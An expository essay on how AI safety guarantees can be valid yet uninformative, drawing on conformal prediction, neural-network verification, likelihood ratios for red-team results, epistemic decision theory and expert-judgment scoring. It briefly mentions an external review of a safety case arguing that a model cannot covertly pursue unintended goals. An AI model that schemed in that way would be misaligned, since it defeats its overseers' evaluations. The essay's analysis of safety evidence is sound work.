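# Validity and informativeness in AI safety evidence

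## How can a safety guarantee be true and say nothing?

Developers, auditors and regulators rely on guarantees when they judge whether an AI system is safe. A guarantee is valid if it holds as often, or as universally, as its makers claim. It is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities people couldn't already rule out without it. A guarantee can be valid and completely uninformative. For example, a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −100 and +100 °C will never be wrong, but it won't help anyone decide what to wear. A guarantee like this, which would hold whatever the facts were, is vacuous.

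Most weak guarantees still provide some information, so informativeness is a matter of degree. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a product will last 1,000 hours. An engineer can plan around that prediction if the margin is one hour, but knows much less if the margin is 500 hours, because the product may then last anywhere from 500 to 1,500 hours. The paper also gives "0.7 ± 100" as an example of a prediction that is nearly always right but useless.

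The clearest vocabulary for this comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers, called the prediction set. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives two goals for these sets. The first is validity, which means that the chance a set contains the true answer, its coverage probability, should be at least as high as a level the user fixes in advance. The second is what this literature calls efficiency, which means that the sets should be as small as possible. A later review, *Conformal Prediction* (2020), describes validity and efficiency as indices of reliability and informativeness.

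A conformal predictor can be valid without being informative. It relies on a score of how well each candidate answer fits with earlier examples, and *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) stresses that validity holds whichever score the user picks, provided the data are exchangeable (roughly, their order carries no information). A carefully designed score and a random number will both produce prediction sets that contain the right answer 95% of the time. But the sets can differ widely in size, as Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) note in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*. A hospital told only that a diagnostic tool is "valid at 95%" has therefore learned nothing about how good the underlying model is.

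### Statistical and worst-case guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee, which holds at a stated rate. For example, at least 95 in 100 prediction sets will contain the right answer on average. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes the usual form for neural networks, in which a program called a verifier tries to prove that the output meets a specified condition for every input in a specified range. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a family of networks for preventing mid-air collisions between unmanned and other aircraft, which researchers use as a benchmark for checking such properties.

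One counterexample refutes a worst-case guarantee. A 95% guarantee survives five failures in a hundred, because it allowed for them.

Statistical and worst-case guarantees also have different limits. Statistical guarantees can miss rare events, as the NSF workshop report points out, and they depend on assumptions about where the inputs come from, which may fail once people use the system. When the failure rate is itself an estimate, the true rate may also exceed the certified limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by sampling their behaviour, accepts a fixed chance of this. Worst-case guarantees cover every input in a stated set, but nothing outside it. For example, a proof about every image within a tiny distance of one photograph doesn't cover the next photograph. Worst-case guarantees are also hard to verify for large networks.

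Neither kind is safe from emptiness, and in each of the main methods there is a trivial way to reach it.

### The empty extreme of each method

A prediction set that lists every possible label is certain to contain the right one. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, call this full set "trivial and clearly uninformative". They give the example of a medical classifier whose set contains both "healthy" and "sick", so the patient needs another test.

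Full sets waste doctors' time and, more seriously, can hide a high error rate among the remaining cases. They are never wrong, because they include every possible answer, so they raise the average accuracy. Suppose a classifier with a 90% guarantee returns the full set for 50 out of 100 patients. The guarantee permits ten errors, and all ten can fall on the other 50 patients, whose doctors act on the answer. The error rate for those patients is then 20%, and the guarantee still holds. Solomon and colleagues respond by controlling the error rate among the informative sets alone.

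A system that may abstain can trivially avoid mistakes by refusing every question, but then it gives no answers, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. Its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it chose to answer, is undefined because there is nothing to divide by. Even so, on one of the paper's two sets of factual questions, under a scoring rule that penalises mistakes and gives abstention zero, never answering scored higher than using the component trained to decide which answers to release.

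A proven bound is uninformative if it rules out nothing that was possible. Error rates lie between 0 and 1 by definition, so a proof that a model's error rate is at most 1 applies equally to every model. This is a practical problem in learning theory, where researchers try to prove limits on a model's errors on new data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives an upper limit above 100% as its example of a vacuous bound, and attributes such results largely to the very large number of parameters in modern networks.

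Bounds can also be correct but uninformative when a verifier pushes a range of inputs through a network layer by layer. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof-checking language Lean, explains that this is easy to make sound but can be loose, because plain intervals do not track how quantities vary together. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. In deep networks the looseness accumulates, and the bounds, though still correct, "often become vacuous", according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

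The last case is a safety test that dangerous and harmless models both pass. Testers can truthfully report that they saw no harmful behaviour and no dangerous ability, but they would have reported the same for either model. Ordinary software has a more obvious form of this problem. *Bounded Loops* (2026) examines programs that run an AI agent repeatedly until an automatic check, or gate, accepts its work. It defines a gate as vacuous if it also accepts work that is missing or empty. For example, a gate that requires "no test failed" is vacuous if it passes when there are no tests. The catalogue of gates that the paper examines contained 47 vacuous ones, and its own test suite contained another 14. The paper argues that reviewers miss them because each assertion is true when read on its own.

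### Two words with two meanings

"Validity" has another established use, from psychological testing, where it concerns whether a test measures what people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea, under the name construct validity, to 445 benchmarks for language models. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) defines validity for policymakers as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) brings the same concern to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. "Measurement validity" is the better name for this use.

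The two senses are independent. A set of multiple-choice science questions can give a correct 95% confidence interval for a model's score, even if the score is a poor measure of the "reasoning" that a press release attributes to the model. Researchers also attend to the two separately. Of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, while only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Poor measurement still makes a claim less informative, because a precise and correct claim about the wrong quantity rules out little about the right one.

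"Coverage" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In conformal prediction, it is the chance that a prediction set contains the truth. In research on abstention, including Terven and colleagues and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), it is the share of questions that a system answers. A predictor that lists every label therefore has 100% coverage in the first sense, while a model that refuses every question has 0% in the second, though both are uninformative. Calling the first measure "coverage probability" and the second "answer rate" avoids the confusion.

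### Calibration and sharpness

Even a careful check of a forecaster's record may not expose an uninformative forecast. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a simulation to show why.

In each of 10,000 cases, the simulation draws a number m from N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draws the outcome from N(m,1). In weather terms, m is the current state of the atmosphere and the outcome is tomorrow's weather. An ideal forecaster sees m and forecasts N(m,1). A "climatological" forecaster ignores m and always forecasts N(0,2), which is the correct long-run distribution of outcomes because the variance of m and the variance around m add up to 2.

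Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The standard check finds, for each outcome, the probability that the forecast had assigned to values at or below it. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them fall below 0.1 and half fall below 0.5. Both forecasters pass this check, and so do two others designed to have faults. The first sees m but mixes into each forecast a second bell curve, shifted at random one unit up or down. The second, named after Hamill, who devised an earlier example of this kind, assigns each case at random to one of three biased students.

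| Forecaster | 90% intervals that contained the outcome | Average width of those intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused (blends in a shifted curve) | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's (three biased students) | 89.5% | 3.62 |

The four forecasters differ little in the middle column, but their interval widths set them apart. Because the climatological forecaster ignores m, its intervals are about 1.41 times (the square root of 2) as wide as the ideal forecaster's. Gneiting and colleagues call this second property sharpness, meaning how concentrated a forecast is, whatever the outcome. Sharpness alone has no merit, since a forecaster can always announce a tiny interval and miss, so they recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

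The climatological forecast places nine outcomes in ten within about 2.3 units of zero. That is informative to someone who has never seen the data, but on any day it adds nothing for someone who has the long-run records. How informative a forecast is therefore depends on what its user already knew. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) applies the same comparison to prediction sets by measuring how much a set shrinks when the predictor receives additional information.

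### The likelihood ratio

A clean test result has no width to measure, so its informativeness needs a different yardstick. The usual one is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests. The ratio acts on odds by multiplication:

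odds of danger after the test = odds of danger before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a red-team campaign has a 0.9 probability of eliciting harmful behaviour from a dangerous model and a 0.1 probability of eliciting it from an acceptable one. If the campaign finds nothing, that result had a probability of 0.1 if the model is dangerous and 0.9 if it is acceptable, so the likelihood ratio is 1/9. A reviewer who began at even odds should now put the probability of danger at 10%, and one who began at 20% should put it just below 3%.

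Analysts often express the strength of such evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of 9 provides 3.17 bits.

Now suppose the campaign would also elicit apparent harm from an acceptable model with probability 0.9, perhaps because its scoring counts any mention of chemistry as harmful. A clean result then has a probability of 0.1 in both cases. The ratio is 1, so the result provides zero bits of evidence and the reviewers' estimates stay at 50% and 20%. The ratio is also 1 for a test so weak that dangerous and acceptable models both come through it clean 99 times in 100.

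Kaur concludes from the comparison that the attack success rate red-teamers commonly report, the share of attempts that produced harm, omits how the procedure performs against an acceptable system. The two campaigns that succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous model would look equally strong by that measure, though a clean result from one carries 3.17 bits and from the other none. If such a campaign succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, a clean result would carry about 0.6 bits.

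Kaur chose these probabilities to show the structure, and in practice testers seldom know either of them. Barrett and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. For each body of evidence, they asked whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses. They answered in words such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of numbers because they judged the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent.

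## Why not always prefer the vaguer claim?

The advantage of vague claims is that they are less likely to be false. "The liquid is red or white" is true whenever "the liquid is red" is true, and also if the liquid is white. Karl Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) gives the general rule that the more a statement asserts, the less probable it is. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would therefore always pick the emptiest claim. *Guessing as Compression* points out that "some country will win the World Cup" is a great guess by that standard.

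Popper concluded that high probability cannot be an aim of science. Scientists want theories that rule out a lot and that a severe test could refute, not what he called "highly probable trivialities".

### Truth and the avoidance of error

William James (1897), in *The Will to Believe*, treated knowing the truth and avoiding error as separate aims, which he called "two separable laws". A person who believes nothing never makes a mistake, but never gets anything right either. James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. James compared this to a general telling soldiers to stay out of every battle rather than risk a single wound.

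James conceded to Clifford that it is wise to wait for evidence when nothing urgent depends on the answer, which he thought was true of most scientific questions. Waiting stops being safe when the choice is forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid making it. Decisions about releasing AI models are forced in this sense, because the model is either on the market or off it while a regulator puts off deciding.

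James didn't say how much risk of error a piece of information is worth. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a formula for this in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), which treats choosing what to believe like any other decision under uncertainty. Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* describes an inquirer who has a question with a finite list of answers, exactly one of which is true. The inquirer may accept a single answer, a combination such as "red or white", or the whole list, which amounts to suspending judgment.

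Two numbers describe each candidate answer A. Q(A) is the inquirer's probability that A is true. M(A) measures how much A leaves open, and in the 1967 book it is simply the share of the listed answers that A doesn't exclude. The information in A is then 1 − M(A), and the expected value of accepting A is a weighted average of truth and information:

α × Q(A) + (1 − α) × (1 − M(A))

Dividing by α and dropping a constant doesn't change how the answers rank. It gives the simpler form that appears in Levi (2005), *Degrees of Belief*:

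value of A = Q(A) − q × M(A), where q = (1 − α)/α

Levi requires that no false answer, however informative, be worth more than a true one, which keeps q between 0 and 1. In *Full Belief*, Kyburg calls q an "index of caution". The name is confusing because a higher q puts more weight on information and so makes the inquirer bolder, and Levi himself speaks of boldness.

*Potential Answers* (Olsson, 2006) gives the example of a chemist predicting the colour of a liquid after a reaction. The chemist assigns probability 0.9 to red, 0.09 to white and 0.01 to blue. The table gives the value of three possible answers for a chemist who cares nothing for information (q = 0) and for two bolder chemists.

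| Answer | Q | M | Value at q = 0 | Value at q = 0.2 | Value at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.83 | **0.80** |
| Red or white | 0.99 | 2/3 | 0.99 | **0.86** | 0.79 |
| Red, white or blue | 1.00 | 1 | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.70 |

At q = 0.3, the chemist should predict red and might skip the experiment. At q = 0.2, the best answer is "red or white", and the chemist may want to run the experiment. At q = 0, the best answer is the whole list, whatever the probabilities are. Equivalently, the chemist can reject every option whose probability is below q divided by the number of options. For q = 0.3 that cut-off is 0.1, which excludes white, and for q = 0.2 it is about 0.067, which keeps it.

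Levi, unlike Popper, measures probability and content separately. Under Popper's rule, the more informative of two claims is the less probable one. In Levi's scheme, "red" is exactly as informative as "blue" but ninety times as probable, so an inquirer can sometimes accept a specific answer with little risk of error.

The formula doesn't determine q, and high values lead to strange results. Seidenfeld notes that an inquirer with q = 1 may come to fully believe an answer that is only slightly more probable than it would be if all the answers were equally likely. With 100 possible answers, the inquirer could fully believe one with a probability just over 1%, as long as each of the others was just under 1%.

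### Why people prefer narrow estimates

People who use estimates also trade some accuracy for precision. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants learned that the correct number was 159, then chose between "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Although only the wide estimate included the correct number, 90% preferred the narrow one.

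Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, suggest that people judge an error against the precision the estimator claimed. Yaniv and Foster measure this by dividing the distance between the truth and the interval's midpoint by the interval's width. If the true value is 159, "140 to 150" is off by 14 with a width of 10, a ratio of 1.4. "130 to 132" is off by 28 with a width of 2, a ratio of 14, so it looks much worse.

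In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster also studied how people produce estimates. They asked 43 people 42 general-knowledge questions and told them to give intervals that they were 95% sure contained the answer. Only 43% of the intervals did. Nobody was well calibrated, and the typical participant would have needed intervals 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time.

A separate group answered the same questions as if a friend had asked them in conversation, choosing from scales that ran from coarse to fine. Their intervals were about as wide as the first group's, so asking for 95% confidence seems to have made little difference. Wider intervals still tended to come with larger errors, with an average correlation of 0.76, so a reader could use the width as a rough guide to the likely size of the error.

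Yaniv and Foster also suggest that estimators lean towards narrow estimates because listeners can appreciate precision immediately but usually find out much later whether the estimate was right.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue in *Good Guesses* that it can be rational to accept a lower probability of being right to make a more informative claim. In their example, Latif has to choose between four law schools. Of earlier applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University (NYU). "Yale" is a natural guess about where Latif will go, even though "not Yale" is more probable. "Yale or Harvard" is also natural. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a weird guess, although it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70% versus 68%).

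They account for this with a formula of their own:

expected value of a guess = probability that it is true × J^(share of the options it rules out)

J, which is at least 1, represents how much the guesser values information. At J = 1, the best guess is the whole list. As J rises, the best guess narrows to "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" above 1.67, "Yale or Harvard" above 2.80, and "Yale" above 10.25. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is never best, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as many schools and is more probable.

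The formula avoids an oddity in Levi's. If the question is only whether Latif will go to Yale, Levi's formula gives "yes" a negative value for an inquirer with q above 0.76. The contradiction "he will and he won't" gets zero, so it ranks higher than "yes". But Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that Dorst and Mandelkern's version breaks some plausible constraints on good guesses, and offers an alternative. Linnemann and Azhar add that a guess the theory permits can still be a poor one if the guesser's probabilities are open to change.

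In an essay on interval estimates, Dorst and Mandelkern use the theory to explain results like Yaniv and Foster's. They suggest that when a researcher asks for a 90% interval, people give the kind of guess that would be useful in conversation. People aren't confident in these guesses, and in one experiment, those who had given ten 90% intervals estimated that about six were right. Genuine 90% intervals would be too wide for daily life. For example, a guest who promises to arrive at "5:30ish" would have to say "between 5 and 8".

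One reader objected that this doesn't make the answers rational, because people who understand what a 90% interval is, and would gain from giving one, are making a mistake when they give a narrower interval. Dorst replied that most of these experiments don't reward people in a way that makes honest intervals their best strategy, and that such a reward is hard to design. For example, a participant could win a prize for being right exactly 90% of the time by giving nine intervals from zero to infinity and one absurd interval that is sure to miss. A developer could use the same trick on a safety standard that checked only the hit rate of its intervals. The interval score prevents this by penalising width as well as misses.

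### The argument from the cost of false assurance

None of this shows that narrow claims are right for safety. Nobody was harmed when a participant misjudged the size of the United Nations, whereas people may rely on a false claim that an AI system is safe. That suggests an argument for making safety claims vague:

1. False assurance costs more than missed assurance. Trusting a dangerous system can be disastrous, while doubting a safe one usually means delay.
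2. Wider claims are less often false.
3. Safety claims should therefore be as wide as possible.

False assurance is plausibly worse than missed assurance for systems that could cause a catastrophe, but not for every system. Kyburg imagines an antibiotic that has about an 80% chance of being non-toxic for pigs and the same chance for humans. The disease it cures rarely kills pigs but almost always kills people. It would make sense to give the drug to sick children and not to sick pigs, although the evidence of safety is the same and the stakes are higher for the children. The ratio of what people risk to what they stand to gain determines how probable safety must be before they should act. For an AI system that catches a fatal illness early, missed assurance could be the worse error.

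Wider claims are less often false only if they contain the narrower ones. The estimate "50 to 130" is much wider than "140 to 170", but only the narrower one includes the correct number of United Nations members, 159. Widening a claim can also add less to its chance of being true each time. In Olsson's example, changing the chemist's answer from "red" to "red or white" makes it 9 percentage points more likely to be true. Adding blue gains only one more point and leaves an answer that excludes nothing.

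Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the harm comes from bad decisions, and a claim that is compatible with every decision doesn't change any of them. Levi lets people who can't settle on one probability hold a set of them, and choose any option that is best according to at least one probability in the set. Suppose a system gains 1 each time it works and loses 99 each time it fails, while leaving it off gains nothing. Using it is better on average if the chance of failure is below 1%. Under Levi's rule, an operator who knows only that the chance lies between 0 and 1 may use the system or leave it off, just as they could before.

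An estimate of "between 0 and 1" is true, but it leaves the decision to the default. If the system runs unless someone objects, it will run, and the analyst will have done nothing to prevent the harm that motivated the argument.

The argument also confuses caution in what people assert with caution in what they do. A doctor can put the chance of a brain haemorrhage at 2% and still order a scan, because missing a haemorrhage is much worse than doing an unnecessary scan. Reporting the chance as "0 to 60%" wouldn't make the scan more justified, and it would deprive the next doctor of a useful number. Early in his career, Levi defended a similar distinction against Richard Rudner, who had argued that scientists must weigh the seriousness of mistakes when they accept a hypothesis. In Seidenfeld's account, Levi answered that inquiry has its own cognitive values, which people shouldn't conflate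 with economic, ethical or political values.

The distinction is harder to maintain when a statement is itself an act. Signing a safety certificate, for example, may put a product on the market, so an auditor should demand more evidence before signing when a mistake would be worse. But the auditor can do this without making the underlying estimate vaguer.

The case for wide intervals is stronger when the developer bears the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator allows release only if the developer shows that a model fails in fewer than 1% of cases, and an honest analysis puts the failure rate between 0 and 20%. The developer hasn't met the condition, so the release should wait, even though the analysis doesn't show that the model is unsafe. An analyst who used optimistic assumptions to shrink the interval to between 0 and 0.8% would remove a good reason for delay.

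With the same interval, the model would go ahead under the opposite rule, which blocks it only if someone shows that it fails in more than 1% of cases. The two rules also give developers opposite incentives. A developer who has to demonstrate safety will want to run more tests and narrow the interval, but one whose critics have to demonstrate danger benefits from leaving it wide.

A wide interval that honestly reflects uncertainty can be useful, but mostly because of the decision rule applied to it. Under that rule, an interval of 0 to 100% would justify the same delay as 0 to 20%, and so would having no estimate at all. The delay is reasonable only if more evidence could end it.

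### Why total caution cannot learn

An analyst can be too cautious to learn from any amount of evidence. To learn from data, an analyst needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before any test. Choosing a single prior can seem arbitrary, so a cautious analyst might use a set of them, update each one on the data, and report the whole range of results. The most cautious version includes every prior that the laws of probability allow. Levi discusses this set as the only one that logic alone could justify. But if an analyst starts with it, the range never narrows, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

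A common family of priors, the beta distributions, shows why. Each has an expected failure rate, t, and a strength, s, which works like a number of imaginary trials that the analyst has already seen. After k failures in n real trials, the expected failure rate is

(s × t + k) / (s + n)

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a prior with t = 0.5 and s = 2 gives an expected failure rate of about 0.1%. A prior with t = 0.99 and s = 1,000,000 gives 98.9%, because its million imaginary trials far outweigh the thousand real ones. More trials would eventually lower that estimate, but for any finite number of trials, a strong enough prior still gives an estimate close to 1. The top of the range therefore stays at 1. Equally strong optimistic priors keep the bottom at 0, even if the system fails constantly.

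The statistician Peter Walley's imprecise beta model, from *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), avoids this by restricting how stubborn a prior can be. The analyst fixes s and lets only t vary between 0 and 1. The expected failure rate then lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Trials | Failures | Range with every prior admitted | Range in Walley's model |
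|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 16.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 2.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 0 to 100% | 2.9% to 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 0.2% |

Both analysts begin by admitting that they know nothing about the failure rate, but only one can learn about it. For the operator who gains 1 when the system works and loses 99 when it fails, 199 trials without a failure bring the upper end of Walley's range below 1%. Using the system is then the only option Levi's rule allows, provided the trials resemble the conditions of use.

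The drawback is that the data don't determine s, so somebody has to choose it. The operator would need 100 clean trials with s = 1 and 991 with s = 10. Levi would let inquirers revise which priors they admit when they have good reason to. But a developer who could choose s after seeing the results could choose whichever value let the system pass.

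## How can informativeness be measured?

More evidence can narrow an interval, but analysts also have to choose between estimates from different people or methods when one is narrower and another is more often right. They can weigh validity against informativeness in three main ways. They can use a single score that penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value. They can require validity and then choose the narrowest estimate that meets the requirement. Or they can multiply a measure of validity by a measure of information. These methods can lead to different choices from the same set of estimates.

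### A single score for width and misses

The interval score applies to a forecaster who states an interval and a confidence level, written 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Once the true answer is available,

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the interval missed the truth

Lower is better, and an interval that contains the truth pays only for its width.

For example, the true number in the United Nations question from Yaniv and Foster's experiment was 159. The estimate "50 to 300" scores 250 at every confidence level. The estimate "140 to 150" is 10 wide and misses by 9, so it scores 10 + 18/α.

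| Confidence level | α | "140 to 150" | "50 to 300" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | **46** | 250 |
| 90% | 0.1 | **190** | 250 |
| 92.5% | 0.075 | 250 | 250 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 370 | **250** |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1,810 | **250** |

The participants who preferred the narrow estimate were therefore right by this score if they read it as a 90% interval, and wrong if they read it as a 95% one. Missing by one unit is penalized as much as 20 extra units of width at 90% confidence, and as much as 200 at 99%. An analyst who chose the level after seeing the answer could make either estimate score better, so the analyst should fix the level beforehand, based on how serious a miss would be.

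The factor 2/α ensures that forecasters get the lowest average score by reporting an honest interval, which leaves out a probability of α/2 at each end. Raising the top of an interval by one unit always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the truth lies above the interval. These two effects balance on average when the chance that the truth lies above the interval is α/2, and the same reasoning applies at the bottom.

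Gneiting and colleagues call a scoring rule proper if forecasting the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

The Brier score, a strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events, shows why such rules reward calibration and sharpness together. A forecaster who gives an event probability p pays (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. If the event's real probability is q, the expected penalty is

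(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration and is zero when p equals q. The second is the uncertainty that remains for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. It is smaller when q is close to 0 or 1, so forecasters can reduce it by finding information that separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated and has an average penalty of 0.25. A second forecaster uses a barometer to say 90% on some days and 10% on the others, is also calibrated, and has an average penalty of 0.09. A third reads the same barometer but rounds the forecasts to 100% and 0%, which adds 0.01 for miscalibration and raises the average penalty to 0.10.

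The third forecaster scores much better than the first, even though it rains on a tenth of the days given a 0% chance of rain. A single score lets informativeness make up for miscalibration, and how far it does so depends on the score. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the third forecaster would receive an infinite penalty the first time it rained on a "0%" day.

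Proper scores can distinguish between forecasters when a calibration check can't. In the simulation where four forecasters all looked calibrated, Gneiting and colleagues found average logarithmic scores of 1.41 for the ideal forecaster, 1.52 for Hamill's, 1.53 for the unfocused one and 1.75 for the climatological one. Ranking the forecasters by interval width gives the same order.

### Validity first, sharpness second

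People who need a guarantee to hold can refuse to give it up for more information. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. This rule excludes the forecaster who says 0% and 100%, because those forecasts are miscalibrated, and ranks the forecaster who says 10% and 90% above the one who always says 50%.

This rule can fail if the calibration check misses errors. Gneiting and colleagues show that a forecaster can pass the usual check while being sharper, on average, than someone who knows the true distributions. Suppose stormy and calm days alternate, and the outcome has a variance of 1 on stormy days and 0.01 on calm ones. Their method can produce forecasts with a variance of 0.52 on stormy days, which is too narrow, and 0.13 on calm days, which is too wide. The errors cancel when the check pools all the days, so a contest for the sharpest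 calibrated forecaster would reward overconfidence about storms. Checking stormy and calm days separately would reveal the errors.

A pass-or-fail check is also crude when there are few answers to check against, as is usual when analysts turn to experts because data are scarce.

### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed what is now known as the classical model, which scores experts on both validity and informativeness. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, ice sheets and the long eruption on Montserrat. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works.

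Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each uncertain quantity. The analyst mixes the quantities of interest with calibration questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained *Salmonella*. The answer was 200, and the experts' 50th percentiles averaged 533.

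An expert's statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. For example, if seven of ten answers fall outside an expert's 90% intervals, that probability is about nine in a million.

The information score compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution that represents knowing very little. The three percentiles divide the scale into four ranges, to which the expert gives probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If p is the expert's probability for a range and r is the background's,

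information = sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four ranges

If the background spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1,000, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 100, 200 and 300 scores 1.19. An expert whose percentiles are 50, 500 and 950 scores 0, because these match the background's.

The choice of background affects the comparison. By default, it covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, plus a 10% margin, so one expert's extreme estimate can widen it. If it ran from 0 to 10,000, the same two experts would score 3.36 and 2.04, and the second would look fairly informative even though their estimates hadn't changed. Colson and Cooke therefore treat information scores as comparable within a study but not between studies.

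The analyst multiplies accuracy by information to get each expert's combined score. Experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold get zero weight, and the rest get weights in proportion to their combined scores. The weighted average of their distributions is the panel's answer.

The product of accuracy and informativeness depends mostly on accuracy. Across 33 studies, the most accurate expert on a panel typically had a p-value about 890,000 times that of the least accurate, while informativeness varied far less. An expert with badly calibrated intervals can therefore hardly ever compensate by making them narrower. Higher informativeness can, however, offset a slightly lower accuracy. In a study labelled "Arsenic", the weighted panel had an accuracy of 0.04 and the equally weighted panel 0.06, but the weighted panel had the higher product because it was 2.5 times as informative. Under a rule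 that first rejected any panel with an accuracy below 0.05, the equally weighted panel would have won.

Most experts score poorly. In the 33 studies, from 2006 to 2015, 227 of the 320 experts had an accuracy below 0.05. If all had been well calibrated, about 16 would have. Colson and Cooke conclude in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that experts' judgments need validation. Cooke and colleagues found a similar share, about three-quarters, when they extended the data to 530 experts in 49 studies.

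Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, but analysts scored both methods on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting. Clemen, who first raised this objection, removed one question at a time and used the others to predict it. Performance weighting then did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later applied the same method to 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two weightings.

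Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Removing an answer always lowers the weight of the expert who predicted it best. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.

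Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, averaging over every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later found that it did better in 42 of 49 studies. They also shuffled the answers among panel members to see whether differences between experts were due to luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

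This is good evidence that some experts are reliably better than others, but the size of the benefit is less certain. With ten calibration questions, each test uses only two answers. Success is also measured by Cooke's own score, which multiplies accuracy by informativeness. On the held-out questions, performance weighting had an average accuracy of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting, and scored higher overall because it was more informative. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither figure is worrying, but someone who cared only about validity would have no reason to switch to performance weighting.

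### Estimating how much AI helps attackers

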